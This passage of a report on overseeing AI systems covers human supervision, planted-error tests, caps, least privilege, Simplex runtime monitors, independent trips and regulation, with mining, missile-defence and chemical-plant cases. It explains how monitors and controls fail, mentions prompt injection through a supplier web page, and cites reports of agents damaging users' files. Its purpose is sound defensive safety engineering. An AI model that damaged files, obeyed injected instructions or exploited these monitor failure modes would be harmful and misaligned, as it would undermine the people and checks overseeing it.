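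Supervisors may also stop checking an agent's actions over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Reports of damage don't show how often users prevented it, so they can help explain why review fails but not how often it fails.

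In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said their monitoring varied with the perceived risk of the task, their trust in the agent, their available time and their fatigue. If these self-reports are accurate, supervisors will probably catch a smaller share of errors after a long run of good results, even though the system's remaining errors are just as dangerous.

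### The best fail-safe, or a person to blame?

Scharre argues for human supervision mainly because it limits the damage a failing system can do. For example, people approved or triggered both Patriot shootdowns, but they then halted the system. A fully autonomous version might have shot down many more aircraft.

People can also use knowledge that the machine lacks. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack, but he reasoned that a real first strike would not consist of only five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right; the system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. The case shows how valuable a supervisor can be, but one success is not enough to estimate how often people catch such errors.

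In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for human judgement from the experience of making a bad decision. As a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised soldiers to fire at a target that snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts all indicated was the enemy. They fired at the wrong location, and two US Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but that a person should still make the decision in close ground combat, where soldiers have to infer what people intend from their behaviour and surroundings. This is a reasonable argument about what machines lack, but the incident is better evidence for the value of good information, because Ramos, like the Patriot crews, had several sources that agreed with each other and were wrong.

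Critics reply that the person often supervises in name only. Hawley quotes the general who asked for the Patriot study on how hard it is to stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 35 years working on Patriot, Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, argues that under time pressure, commanders stop evaluating a recommendation and only confirm that it followed the correct procedure. This argument is theoretical and has no supporting data, but it fits the account of the Tornado crew.

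Another objection is that supervision can make a bad system look acceptable. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote Green, who argues that people cannot do the oversight that policies require of them, so these policies legitimise faulty algorithms without fixing them. Green would make institutions responsible for oversight instead. Kandikatla and Radeljić also discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for a system they could not really control.

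The Patriot cases only partly support the point about blame. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment he considered hindsight. Central Command, however, announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The two sides are partly discussing different errors. The critics are right that a rushed supervisor with no separate information is unlikely to stop the first error. Scharre is right that the same supervisor may stop the fifth, but that also depends on speed. While Houthi forces were firing missiles at US ships, a Navy crew mistook American jets for cruise missiles and shot one down. According to the investigation in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first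 report of an engagement. A battery that launches every five seconds could empty its magazine in far less time.

### When supervision reduces risk

A supervisor can also refuse good recommendations, so catching some errors is not enough to make supervision worthwhile. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the supervisor catches, and f the share of good recommendations that the supervisor wrongly refuses. Let H be the harm from an error that gets through and D the harm from refusing or delaying a good recommendation. Supervision reduces the average harm when

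e × c × H > (1 − e) × f × D.

At the mine, 2% of recommendations are wrong (e) and the controller catches 80% of those errors (c). If the controller also refuses 5% of good recommendations, supervision helps as long as an error is more than about three times as harmful as a needless refusal. Sending a truck down a road where people are working is surely far worse than keeping the road closed for another ten minutes, so the controller is worth having.

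In missile defence, failing to fire can do more harm than firing by mistake. Slides from a course on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimate that failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Suppose the figures are 1,000 and 10, and 2 in 11 targets are false, as in Iraq. A supervisor who caught half of the false targets would then save lives overall only by refusing fewer than about one in 900 real missiles. Telling crews to be more sceptical would therefore do more harm than good unless they also got better information for distinguishing real targets from false ones. The imbalance was less extreme in the Tornado decision, because the supposed missile threatened the battery and not a city.

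The cases and experiments suggest six conditions that make a supervisor likely to catch errors without refusing too often. Each can be tested by *planting errors*, which means mixing deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the supervisor refuses.

| Condition | Test at the mine |
|---|---|
| The supervisor has information that does not come from the AI system. | Give the software and the controller's map the same false position, and see whether the controller discovers the error by radio or camera. |
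| There is enough time to check. | Shorten the time allowed for a decision until the controller starts missing more errors. |
| The workload is manageable. | Plant errors at 500 and at 1,000 recommendations a day, including in the last hour of a shift. |
| The supervisor knows how the system fails. | Plant kinds of error that the training did not cover. |
| The supervisor can refuse without being punished for it. | Have a production manager press for quick approval while a planted error is on the screen. |
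| The supervisor can stop an action that has already begun. | Make a simulated truck go wrong after approval, and time how long the controller takes to halt it. |

Some of these conditions, such as the length of a shift, are easy to improve later, but others depend on the system's design. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. A buyer should therefore run these tests before signing the contract, while the supplier can still add a camera or a second data source.

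### Running a test with planted errors

Hawley reports that the Defense Science Board recommended similar training for Patriot crews, including confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Counting the results of such training also measures how well the crews perform.

Planted errors should be rare. In Yan's experiment, 7 of 18 actions were excessive, and people who meet an error every few minutes will probably look harder than those who meet one in fifty recommendations. If the mine plants 5 errors a day among 500 recommendations, only about 3% of what the controller sees will be wrong, and the mine will have 50 results after ten days. If the controller catches 40 of those 50, the best estimate of the share caught is 80%, but the true share could plausibly be from 67% to 89%, so the controller would miss between about one and three of the AI's own errors each day. Narrowing the range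 to about five percentage points either way takes 250 planted errors, or 50 days.

The software must cancel each planted recommendation after the controller has answered and before any truck receives it. If that cancellation might fail, the test belongs in a simulator. Tests of an air-defence crew always belong in one. Controllers should know that the mine plants errors, but not which recommendations are planted. Managers should also count how many good recommendations each controller refuses, because a controller who refused everything would catch every planted error. Punishing controllers for missed errors would encourage them to refuse everything.

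Planted errors include only mistakes that the testers could imagine, and these may be easier to spot than the AI's real ones. The mine should also have someone re-examine a random sample of approved recommendations, with plenty of time to do it. If that person finds more errors than the test predicted, either the AI makes more mistakes than the mine assumed or the planted ones were too obvious.

The mine can use the results to set a limit on the workload. If controllers catch 80% of errors at 500 recommendations a day and 50% at 1,000, the mine can hire a second controller and split the work, which would reduce missed errors from 10 a day to 4. If 4 is still too many, a third controller may add little, because the remaining errors are likely to be subtle ones that all three would miss. The mine then needs a safeguard that does not depend on anyone noticing the mistake.

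## Technical limits on what the system can do

Engineers can restrict an AI system so that some of its mistakes do little harm even if nobody notices them. A truck with an engine governor set to 25 km/h won't hit anything at 50 km/h on a level road, whatever command its software sends. Some restrictions, like the governor, apply all the time. Others, like a device that shuts down a plant when the pressure gets too high, act only when something is going wrong.

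### Operating envelopes

The operating envelope for the mine's driverless trucks might be dry roads, visibility of at least 100 metres and a map less than 24 hours old. Outside those conditions, the trucks stop or people drive them, so the trucks drive themselves only in conditions that the test evidence covers.

An operating envelope doesn't protect anyone if the truck can leave it undetected. A weather mast can measure visibility across the site, but it may miss a dust cloud that covers only one ramp, and a scanner can't reliably detect when dust is blocking its view. Engineers also write down only the conditions they think matter. Nobody had a reason to exclude the International Date Line from the F-22's operating envelope until crossing it shut down the jets' computers.

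Envelopes also tend to grow. After a week of rain with the fleet parked, a manager will want to add damp roads to the envelope. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises programmes to record the engineering reasons for any departure from its safety rules, and to have the official who accepts the risk review the departure. A mine could handle requests to widen the envelope in the same way.

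### Caps on speed, area, time and actions

A cap limits a system's damage potential whatever the cause of the failure, so engineers don't have to predict the fault.

| Cap | What it protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Halving a truck's speed cuts its braking distance and impact energy to about a quarter. | A slower truck spends longer in each junction. |
| Area | A truck confined to the pit cannot reach a public road. | If the truck has its own position wrong, it also has the boundary wrong. |
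| Duration | A drone that must land after 20 minutes cannot search for targets for hours. | The time may run out at a dangerous moment, such as halfway across a junction. |
| Number of actions | A software agent limited to ten orders a day can place at most ten wrong ones. | One wrong order may be enormous. |
| Ammunition | An air-defence battery with eight missiles can make at most eight wrong launches. | The battery may run out during a real attack. |

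Capping each battery's launches does not cap the total across all batteries. A central counter could cap the total, but it would need a link to every battery, and an enemy could use up the allowed launches with decoys.

The cap should also be enforced outside the AI. A language model may fail to follow an instruction to spend no more than $5,000, but a limit set at the bank applies either way.

### Narrow permissions and reversible actions

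For software agents, the equivalent of a fence is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, for only as long as the task takes. An agent that orders spare parts for the mine, for example, needs to read the stock list and place orders of up to $5,000 with approved suppliers, but it doesn't need to add suppliers, change bank details or read the payroll. Without permission for those other actions, it cannot take them by mistake or because someone hid an instruction on a supplier's web page (an attack called prompt injection).

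Individually harmless permissions can be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read contracts and send email can leak contracts. Two hundred orders of $5,000 add up to $1 million, so the mine also needs a limit on the daily total. A single broad permission, such as running any script, can make all the narrow ones pointless.

When two actions achieve similar results, the agent should take the one that someone can undo. It can archive a file instead of deleting it, or schedule a payment for the next day instead of sending it at once. Either choice gives a supervisor time to catch an error. The protection fails if nobody checks in time, if a supplier has already shipped parts, or if the agent also has permission to empty the archive. Some decisions, such as launching a missile, have no reversible version.

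### One cycle of a runtime monitor

Fixed caps slow a system down even when there is no danger. A runtime monitor, a separate and simpler system that checks the AI's actions, intervenes only when necessary. The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*, which combines a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify, a simple backup that they can, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for safely testing new controllers on critical systems.

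Suppose a haul truck is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), 40 metres from the stop line of an occupied junction. The monitor checks the AI's plan once a second, and the backup controller can only brake, at 2 m/s².

1. The AI proposes an action, which is to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² for the next second.
2. The monitor predicts the result. The truck would travel 10.25 metres and reach 10.5 m/s, with 29.75 metres left.
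3. The monitor works out whether the backup could still stop the truck in time. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes v²/2a, which here is 10.5²/4, or about 27.6 metres.
4. Because 27.6 is less than 29.75, the monitor permits the action.

A second later, the AI proposes to hold its speed. That would leave 19.25 metres, which is too short, so the monitor replaces the action with full braking. The truck stops about 2 metres before the line.

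If the truck can stop now, and the monitor permits only actions after which the truck can still stop, then it can always stop, regardless of how good the AI is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes the monitor's purpose as limiting the AI's authority to times when the safety assumptions hold, rather than verifying the AI.

A monitor can fail when those assumptions are wrong. The brakes may slow the vehicle by less than 2 m/s² on a wet ramp, or the monitor may get its distance from the same faulty scanner as the AI. It also guards only against the hazards in its rule, so a monitor that checks only the distance to the stop line will not detect a person on the road before the line.

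Some systems have no safe state to fall back on. An air-defence battery can safely hold fire when the target is a friendly aircraft, but not when it is a missile. Nobody can write an equation for a language model's business advice like the one for a vehicle's stopping distance, v²/2a. Engineers have to design the rule for switching to a fallback separately for each use, and for some uses there may be no good rule.

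### The cost of a cautious monitor

If a truck sees 40 metres of clear road and holds a steady speed v, it covers v metres before the next check and then needs room to brake. The monitor therefore permits the speed only if

v + v²/2a ≤ 40.

With dry-road braking of 2 m/s², the highest permitted speed is 10.8 m/s, or 39 km/h. If the engineers assume wet-road braking of 1 m/s², the limit falls to 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. A monitor that always uses the wet-road figure makes trucks 26% slower on such stretches, even on dry days.

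*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) presents a method intended to reduce this loss of performance in mobile robots. A monitor can let the AI act freely only in states from which engineers have proved that the backup can recover, so a proof that covers too few of the safe states restricts the AI unnecessarily. The method works out the safe states for the current context while the robot is running, and can switch between several backup controllers. In the paper's tests, the system stayed safe when faults were injected and when the main controller was an AI trained to imitate examples. The mine could similarly use the dry figure on dry days, which would allow 35% higher speeds, but safety would then also depend on the monitor correctly detecting that the road is dry.

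Another option is a safety filter, which adjusts the AI's action instead of handing control to a backup. Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth between commands. Needless interventions can also create hazards, such as when a truck brakes hard in front of another.

### Independent trips

A *trip* shuts a plant down when a measurement, such as the pressure in a vessel, crosses a fixed limit. Ideally it has its own sensor, logic and valve. It doesn't depend on why the AI acted as it did, so it works equally well whether the cause is a software fault, a bad sensor reading or a hacker.

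A trip can be broken for months before anyone finds out, because it normally does nothing. If hidden faults occur at a rate of λ per year and technicians test the trip every T years, it is out of action for about λT/2 of the time. With one hidden fault every 50 years and a yearly test, that is 0.02 × 1/2, or 1% of the time. Testing every two years would double that to 2%.

Shutting a system down may not be enough, either. Scharre recounts that at Three Mile Island, an automatic shutdown stopped the nuclear reaction, but the core kept producing heat and its cooling had already failed.

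### How much protection two layers give

Suppose an AI controller at a process plant causes a dangerous demand about once a decade (0.1 a year), when only the trip can prevent an accident. If the trip fails on 1 in 100 demands, for reasons unrelated to what caused the demand, the plant has 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year.

Now suppose that in 5% of demands, the fault that misled the AI also blinds the trip. For example, a blocked pipe might feed the same false low pressure to both. The AI adds heat because the pressure looks low, and the trip does nothing for the same reason. If D is the number of demands a year, s the share with a common fault and q the trip's own failure rate, the number of accidents a year is

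D × (s + (1 − s) × q) = 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.006.

| Case | Accidents a year | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| No common faults | 0.0010 | 1,000 years |
| Common fault in 5% of demands | 0.0060 | 170 years |
| The same, with a trip ten times as reliable | 0.0051 | 200 years |
| The same, with an AI that causes half as many demands | 0.0030 | 340 years |
| Common fault in only 1% of demands | 0.0020 | 500 years |

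A much better trip, or a second one on the same pipe, would help little because nearly all the remaining accidents come from the common fault. The money is better spent on a sensor at a different point in the vessel, preferably one that works on a different physical principle, or on a spring-loaded relief valve that needs neither sensor nor power. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems: different algorithms or types of sensor share fewer failures than duplicates do. Different designs can still fail from the same cause, such as a technician calibrating both sensors wrongly on the same day.

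Engineers cannot tell from the plant's record whether a common fault occurs in 5% or 1% of demands. By the rule of three, showing that the figure is below 5% takes about 60 demands without a common fault, or about 600 years of operation at one demand per decade. Engineers therefore have to trace every pipe, cable and power supply that the two layers share, and then create faults on purpose. For example, they can freeze the AI's pressure reading during a test and see whether the trip still acts.

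### A distillation column under AI control

The automation company Yokogawa and the Japanese chemical maker JSR used several of these limits together on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible.

Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning system on a simulator, where its early mistakes could do no damage. Engineers then compared its decisions with past operating data, including data from periods with problems, according to Yokogawa (2022). *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that operators reviewed the AI's recommendations for six months and entered the ones they accepted. The AI controlled the valves directly only after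 this review. It worked within rule-based limits, and the plant kept its alarms, its emergency shutdown and its interlocks, which block an operation unless set conditions are met. Operators could return to conventional control at any time.

In early 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or substandard product. After almost a year of testing, the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control and ran stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. By 2026, the AI had run for more than four years without a problem traced to the model, according to an ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global.

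These figures come from the seller and its customer. The team chose this column because people found it hard to control, so the 40% is a poor guide to savings elsewhere. Four years without a model failure is compatible with a true rate of up to about three failures every four years. The software also changed during that period, when Yokogawa installed a new version in April 2022. The companies do not report how often the limits or interlocks overrode the AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the good record is due to those safeguards.

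The option to stop an AI gives less protection if operators feel they need permission to use it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that nervous operators called several times during the 35 days to ask if they could switch the AI off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

Yokogawa has since put several coordinated AI agents in control of acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents were again trained on a simulator first, and the plant's existing safety functions stayed in place. Yokogawa (2025) reports early reductions of 10–15% in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% in power use. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

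### Google's cooling systems and later trials

In 2016, Google began using AI to recommend settings for cooling its data centres. Two years later, it let the AI apply them directly. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and chooses one that saves energy within the safety limits. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safeguards. The AI discards actions it has low confidence in. The system checks each choice against a list of constraints written by the operators, and the local control system checks it again on arrival. If the AI breaks a constraint, the system switches smoothly to a neutral state, and operators can hand over to conventional rules at any time.

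Efficiency gains over the historical baseline grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gamble and Gao write that they kept the AI in a narrower operating range than necessary, giving up some savings for safety.

A later system from DeepMind and Google provides better evidence, because it alternated daily with a conventional controller for three months at each of two sites. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report energy savings of 9% at a university and 13% at a commercial complex. Their AI uses a group of neural networks to predict each sensor reading. If μ is the average prediction, σ the disagreement among the networks and u the limit, the AI may take an action only if

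μ + ασ ≤ u.

The engineers choose α, which sets the degree of caution. Suppose chilled water must stay below 8°C, and the networks predict 7.5°C with a σ of 0.3°C. With α = 1, the prediction plus ασ is 7.8°C and the action passes. With α = 2, it is 8.1°C and the AI must pick another action, which may use more energy. This filter is not an independent safeguard, because it relies on the same networks that choose the actions. The building's own management system is independent, because it checks each action separately and can change it.

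Setting the limits was difficult. Luo and colleagues needed 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings, and facility managers had never had to state them so exactly. Some combinations left the AI with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The temperature sensors also drifted, which weakens any limit that depends on them.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) reports savings of 14–21% and no breach of a safety limit in 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one breach every four weeks. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), cites a study in which training the AI to imitate existing control and then correcting its chosen actions prevented far more overheating than adding penalties to its training reward.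 This supports putting limits outside the AI, though the review also finds that evidence from real deployments lags behind the research. Savings are also hard to compare between sites, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), and the industry's best-known figure is still Google's 2016 claim of up to 40%.

### When the link to the supervisor fails

A remote stop button needs a working link, and in a war the enemy will try to jam that link. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what an uncrewed vehicle does when it loses contact. Scharre distinguishes three settings.

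| Setting | What the vehicle may do without a link | What it trades away |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Attack only targets that a person has already approved, and defend itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means | It may be destroyed, and it cannot attack targets that appear later. |
| Fail-dangerous | Attack approved targets, and use limited, proportionate lethal force in self-defence | It may mistake a friendly approach for an attack. |
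| Fail-deadly | Attack new targets that it finds itself, and defend itself with lethal force | Nobody can halt a series of wrong attacks. |

Whether a vehicle is fail-safe or fail-deadly also affects what an enemy gains by jamming it. Jamming prevents a fail-safe vehicle from starting new attacks, but it leaves a fail-deadly vehicle's weapon active without a supervisor, which could suit an enemy who wants the weapon to hit the wrong target.

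Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous setting may be justified, but doubts that armed forces need vehicles that choose new targets alone. Jamming rarely blocks all communication, and a short-range, jam-resistant link could let a person in a nearby vehicle approve each attack. Some forces might cut the link on purpose to keep hackers out, but malicious software can still get in during maintenance. A crew on board can also disable a weapon by hand, while a remote supervisor has to rely on software that the same attack may have disabled.

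The mine faces a milder version of this choice. If a fail-safe rule stopped any truck that had had no radio signal for two seconds, a failed radio mast could stop all 100 trucks at once, some of them in junctions where they would block an ambulance. The mine could instead give each truck up to a minute to clear the junction and drive to the nearest parking bay at 10 km/h, using only its own sensors. Each truck could then travel up to 170 metres with nobody able to stop it remotely.

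## Accepting the remaining risk in industry

Regulators and engineers use several tests to decide whether an organisation may accept its residual risk. These tests can give different results when a fleet's average outcome improves but its worst day gets worse.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain and several other countries, an employer must keep risks *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The employer may omit a further safeguard only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. English judges set out this test in 1949, in a case about a coal miner killed when a mine roadway collapsed.

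Suppose collisions between trucks and pickups at the mine would kill one person every 20 years, and separate roads for pickups would prevent four in five of those deaths. Over the mine's remaining 15 years, the roads would save

0.05 × 0.8 × 15 = 0.6 lives.

If the mine values preventing a death at $5 million, the benefit is $3 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject roads that cost $6 million. Under ALARP, the mine has to build them if it treats costs of up to three times the benefit, or $9 million, as proportionate. The law does not fix the multiple, so a mine that wants to avoid the expense can argue for a lower multiple.

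The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. If 100 people share the pickup driving, each has a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year. That is between the two limits, so the mine has to do the calculation.

A calculation based on averages can still miss tail risk. In the earlier fleet example, the driverless trucks cause 0.03 harms a day instead of 0.1, but a shared fault has a 0.0001 chance each day of making all 100 trucks cause harm. Suppose the mine splits the fleet into ten groups with separate maps, radio networks and software, and each group has an independent 0.0001 chance of a fault each day. The average stays at 0.03, but a single fault now causes about 10 harms instead of 100. The calculation would value this safeguard at zero because it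 doesn't reduce the average harm.

The safeguard has value only if the mine counts 100 harms on one day as worse than 100 harms on separate days. Safety engineers do this by limiting *societal risk*, the probability of an accident with many deaths, as well as *individual risk*, one person's yearly probability of death. The Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people should be less likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. The unsplit fleet has a 3.6% yearly chance of a 100-harm day. If one in 100 of those days killed 50 people, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,800, which is above the suggested limit. Few mines have 50 people on their haul roads, but a city with driverless buses has far more on its roads.

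### Comparisons with human drivers

Another approach is to require the new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends that safety be "equivalent or better" compared with what a non-autonomous operation could reasonably achieve. This should hold even if the trucks lose communication with their control system. That condition is valuable because it covers a failure that could affect every truck at once.

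A comparison with the average human driver is easier to pass than the no-worse test. The comparison usually measures harm per trip or per mile, whereas the no-worse test can cover the whole operation, including the extra trips that cheaper driving encourages.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as *careful and competent* human drivers. Regulators can apply this standard to the overall crash rate or to each situation. A car can have a far lower crash rate than careful drivers and still enter a coned-off lane that any careful driver would avoid.

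| Test | Verdict on the unsplit fleet |
|---|---|
| ALARP | It fails if the mine has left out a safeguard whose cost is proportionate, even though the trucks are safer than human drivers. |
| No worse than the system replaced | It passes on average harm, but fails on the worst 1 in 1,000 days, with 11 harms a day against 2.2. |
| Better than the average human | It passes, with 70% less harm for the same number of trips. |
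| Better than the careful human | It passes on average harm if careful drivers cause more than 30% as much as average ones. It fails in any situation where the shared fault makes a truck do something a careful driver would not. |

A manager who wants to approve the fleet can find a test that it passes. To prevent this, the mine should choose the test and the measure of harm before anyone sees the results.

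### Is average human performance the wrong threshold?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) rejects average human performance as a threshold for acceptable risk. The paper is about military AI, but its argument also applies to industry. Traditional risk analysis developed around systems such as nuclear reactors, which do work no human could do, so nobody used human error as the benchmark. Some AI developers now want that benchmark because their systems replace human labour. Khlaaf and Myers West object that safety concerns the harm a system causes while pursuing its purpose, not how well it achieves that purpose. AI also fails in different and less predictable ways than people do, so it should face the same limits as other dangerous technology.

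They also object to who sets the threshold. A company that declares its own product "safer than a human" both estimates the risk and decides to accept it. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis and held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

The usual reply is that refusing a safer machine also costs lives. Kalra and Groves made this case for cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study for RAND, which estimated that waiting for nearly perfect vehicles could cost hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. At the mine, keeping human drivers for three more years while engineers search for the shared fault would cause about 77 extra harms on average:

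(0.1 − 0.03) × 365 × 3 ≈ 77.

This number already includes the chance of the 100-harm day, so the mine cannot dismiss it by pointing to the tail.

The reply depends on knowing the failure rate, though, and the shared fault may be much more likely than the mine assumed without this showing in its records. The reply also leaves out intermediate options, such as running the trucks at lower speeds or away from pickups while the search continues.

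Automation also changes who is at risk. Truck drivers are safer because they are no longer in the trucks, while pickup drivers face a new kind of error. If total deaths fall but pickup drivers' deaths rise, risk has shifted to people who may not have agreed to it, and an average does not show that shift. Comparison with human drivers is a good minimum test and a good reason not to demand perfection, but Khlaaf and Myers West are right that it should not be the only test.

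### Keeping driverless trucks and people apart

In 2014, a driverless haul truck at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia ran over a water cart with a driver in it. According to Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY*, the driver did not know that the truck would turn into his path, and the truck was going too fast to avoid him. On this account, nothing on the truck had broken. The driver had only minor injuries.

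The following year, the state approved its code of practice, which the same article calls the world's first for autonomous mining. The code prioritizes controls that do not depend on anyone guessing correctly. Mine planners should separate driverless trucks from people where possible, control the entrances to the autonomous area, and consider separate roads for light vehicles. They also have to decide where trucks park, refuel and unload, since people and trucks can meet in these places. The system should shut down to a safe condition if part of it fails.

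People still have to enter the area, for instance to repair a truck or reach an injured worker. The Department of Mines and Petroleum recommends physical and virtual barriers around maintenance work, and emergency procedures that can isolate all or part of the area and shut down the vehicles. A member of the autonomous mining team should brief the rescuers and may need to escort them. Mines should rehearse these procedures, because a truck may fail to recognise a rescue crew that drives in unannounced.

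A court can use the code's recommendations to decide what was reasonably practicable, though they are not binding in themselves. A mine may use another method if it is at least as safe. The code excludes remote operations centres and underground coal mines. The state issued it under a 1994 law that it has since replaced. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, a general code updated in August 2026, covers traffic plans and haul road design.

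The international standard is ISO 17757, which was still in preparation when Western Australia wrote its code. The two drafting groups held a joint workshop in 2014 to keep the documents consistent. The 2019 edition of ISO 17757 covers the truck and the rest of the system, including positioning, digital maps, obstacle detection, navigation, communications and the supervisor's equipment. Like the code, the standard does not set a failure rate for deciding whether a particular fleet is safe enough.

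### What the incident records can show

The Jimblebar collision shows that a driverless truck can hit an occupied vehicle, but one incident isn't enough to calculate a collision rate without the number of trips or operating hours. Mining companies often publish the tonnes their trucks have moved, but tonnage is a poor measure of exposure to collisions because a truck on a closed road can move a lot of material without ever meeting a pickup. The number of times trucks cross shared junctions would be a much better measure.

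Even complete records from one mine would cover too few trucks to give a good estimate of the death rate. If 100 driverless trucks run for ten years without killing anyone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 deaths per 1,000 truck-years. If trucks with human drivers kill one person per 2,000 truck-years, the driverless trucks could be six times as dangerous and still have that record. If all of the roughly 5,700 autonomous trucks counted worldwide in July 2026 drove themselves for a year without a death, the bound would be about 1 death per 1,900 truck-years, slightly too high to show that they were at least as safe as trucks with human drivers.

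Mines need to pool their records, including near misses, exposure and software versions. Until they do, the absence of deaths so far is weak evidence for accepting the risk, and physical separation is a better reason because a pickup on its own road cannot meet an autonomous truck at a junction, whatever the truck's software does.

### EU rules for machines that learn or act alone

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machinery sold or put into service in the EU, including machines that learn new actions or work without an operator. Manufacturers must first remove hazards through design, then add protective measures, then inform users about the remaining risk. If current technology cannot fully achieve a safety objective, the machine must come as close as possible. This requirement is similar to ALARP,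 and a machine does not meet it just by being as safe as a human worker.

Under the May 2026 text from the European Union (2026), a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create danger, even while it is learning. The machine must record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

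Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. A remote supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its movements to do so. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor gives an order, so a mistaken start command should not cause it to hit someone.

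The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active. But a lost connection must not create a hazard, and a truck that stops suddenly in a junction may do so. A manufacturer that lets a truck drive to the nearest parking bay after losing its signal, as the mine considered doing, would have to show how the design meets both requirements.

According to the European Parliament, an outside body must assess machine-learning components that perform safety functions if their behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving. "Self-evolving" could mean only machines that keep learning in use, but Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it also includes models that developers train and then freeze before sale. The narrow reading would exempt most current networks that detect people, while the broad one would cover nearly all of them. Intertek sells such assessments, so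 it has an interest in the broad reading, but its reasoning is sound because a frozen network can also behave unpredictably in a situation its training did not cover.

Manufacturers must include the software updates they already plan in their risk assessment. Anyone who later makes an unplanned change must have the machine's conformity assessed again if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and makes new protective measures necessary. A mine that retrains its trucks' detection network could therefore take on duties that normally belong to the manufacturer. Even if a machine meets every requirement, authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall it if it still endangers people.

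### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Machinery makers faced overlapping duties under the Machinery Regulation and the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removes most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation thus becomes the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. According to a UK Government memorandum, the amendment preserves the existing routes for assessing machinery, so the outside assessments remain.

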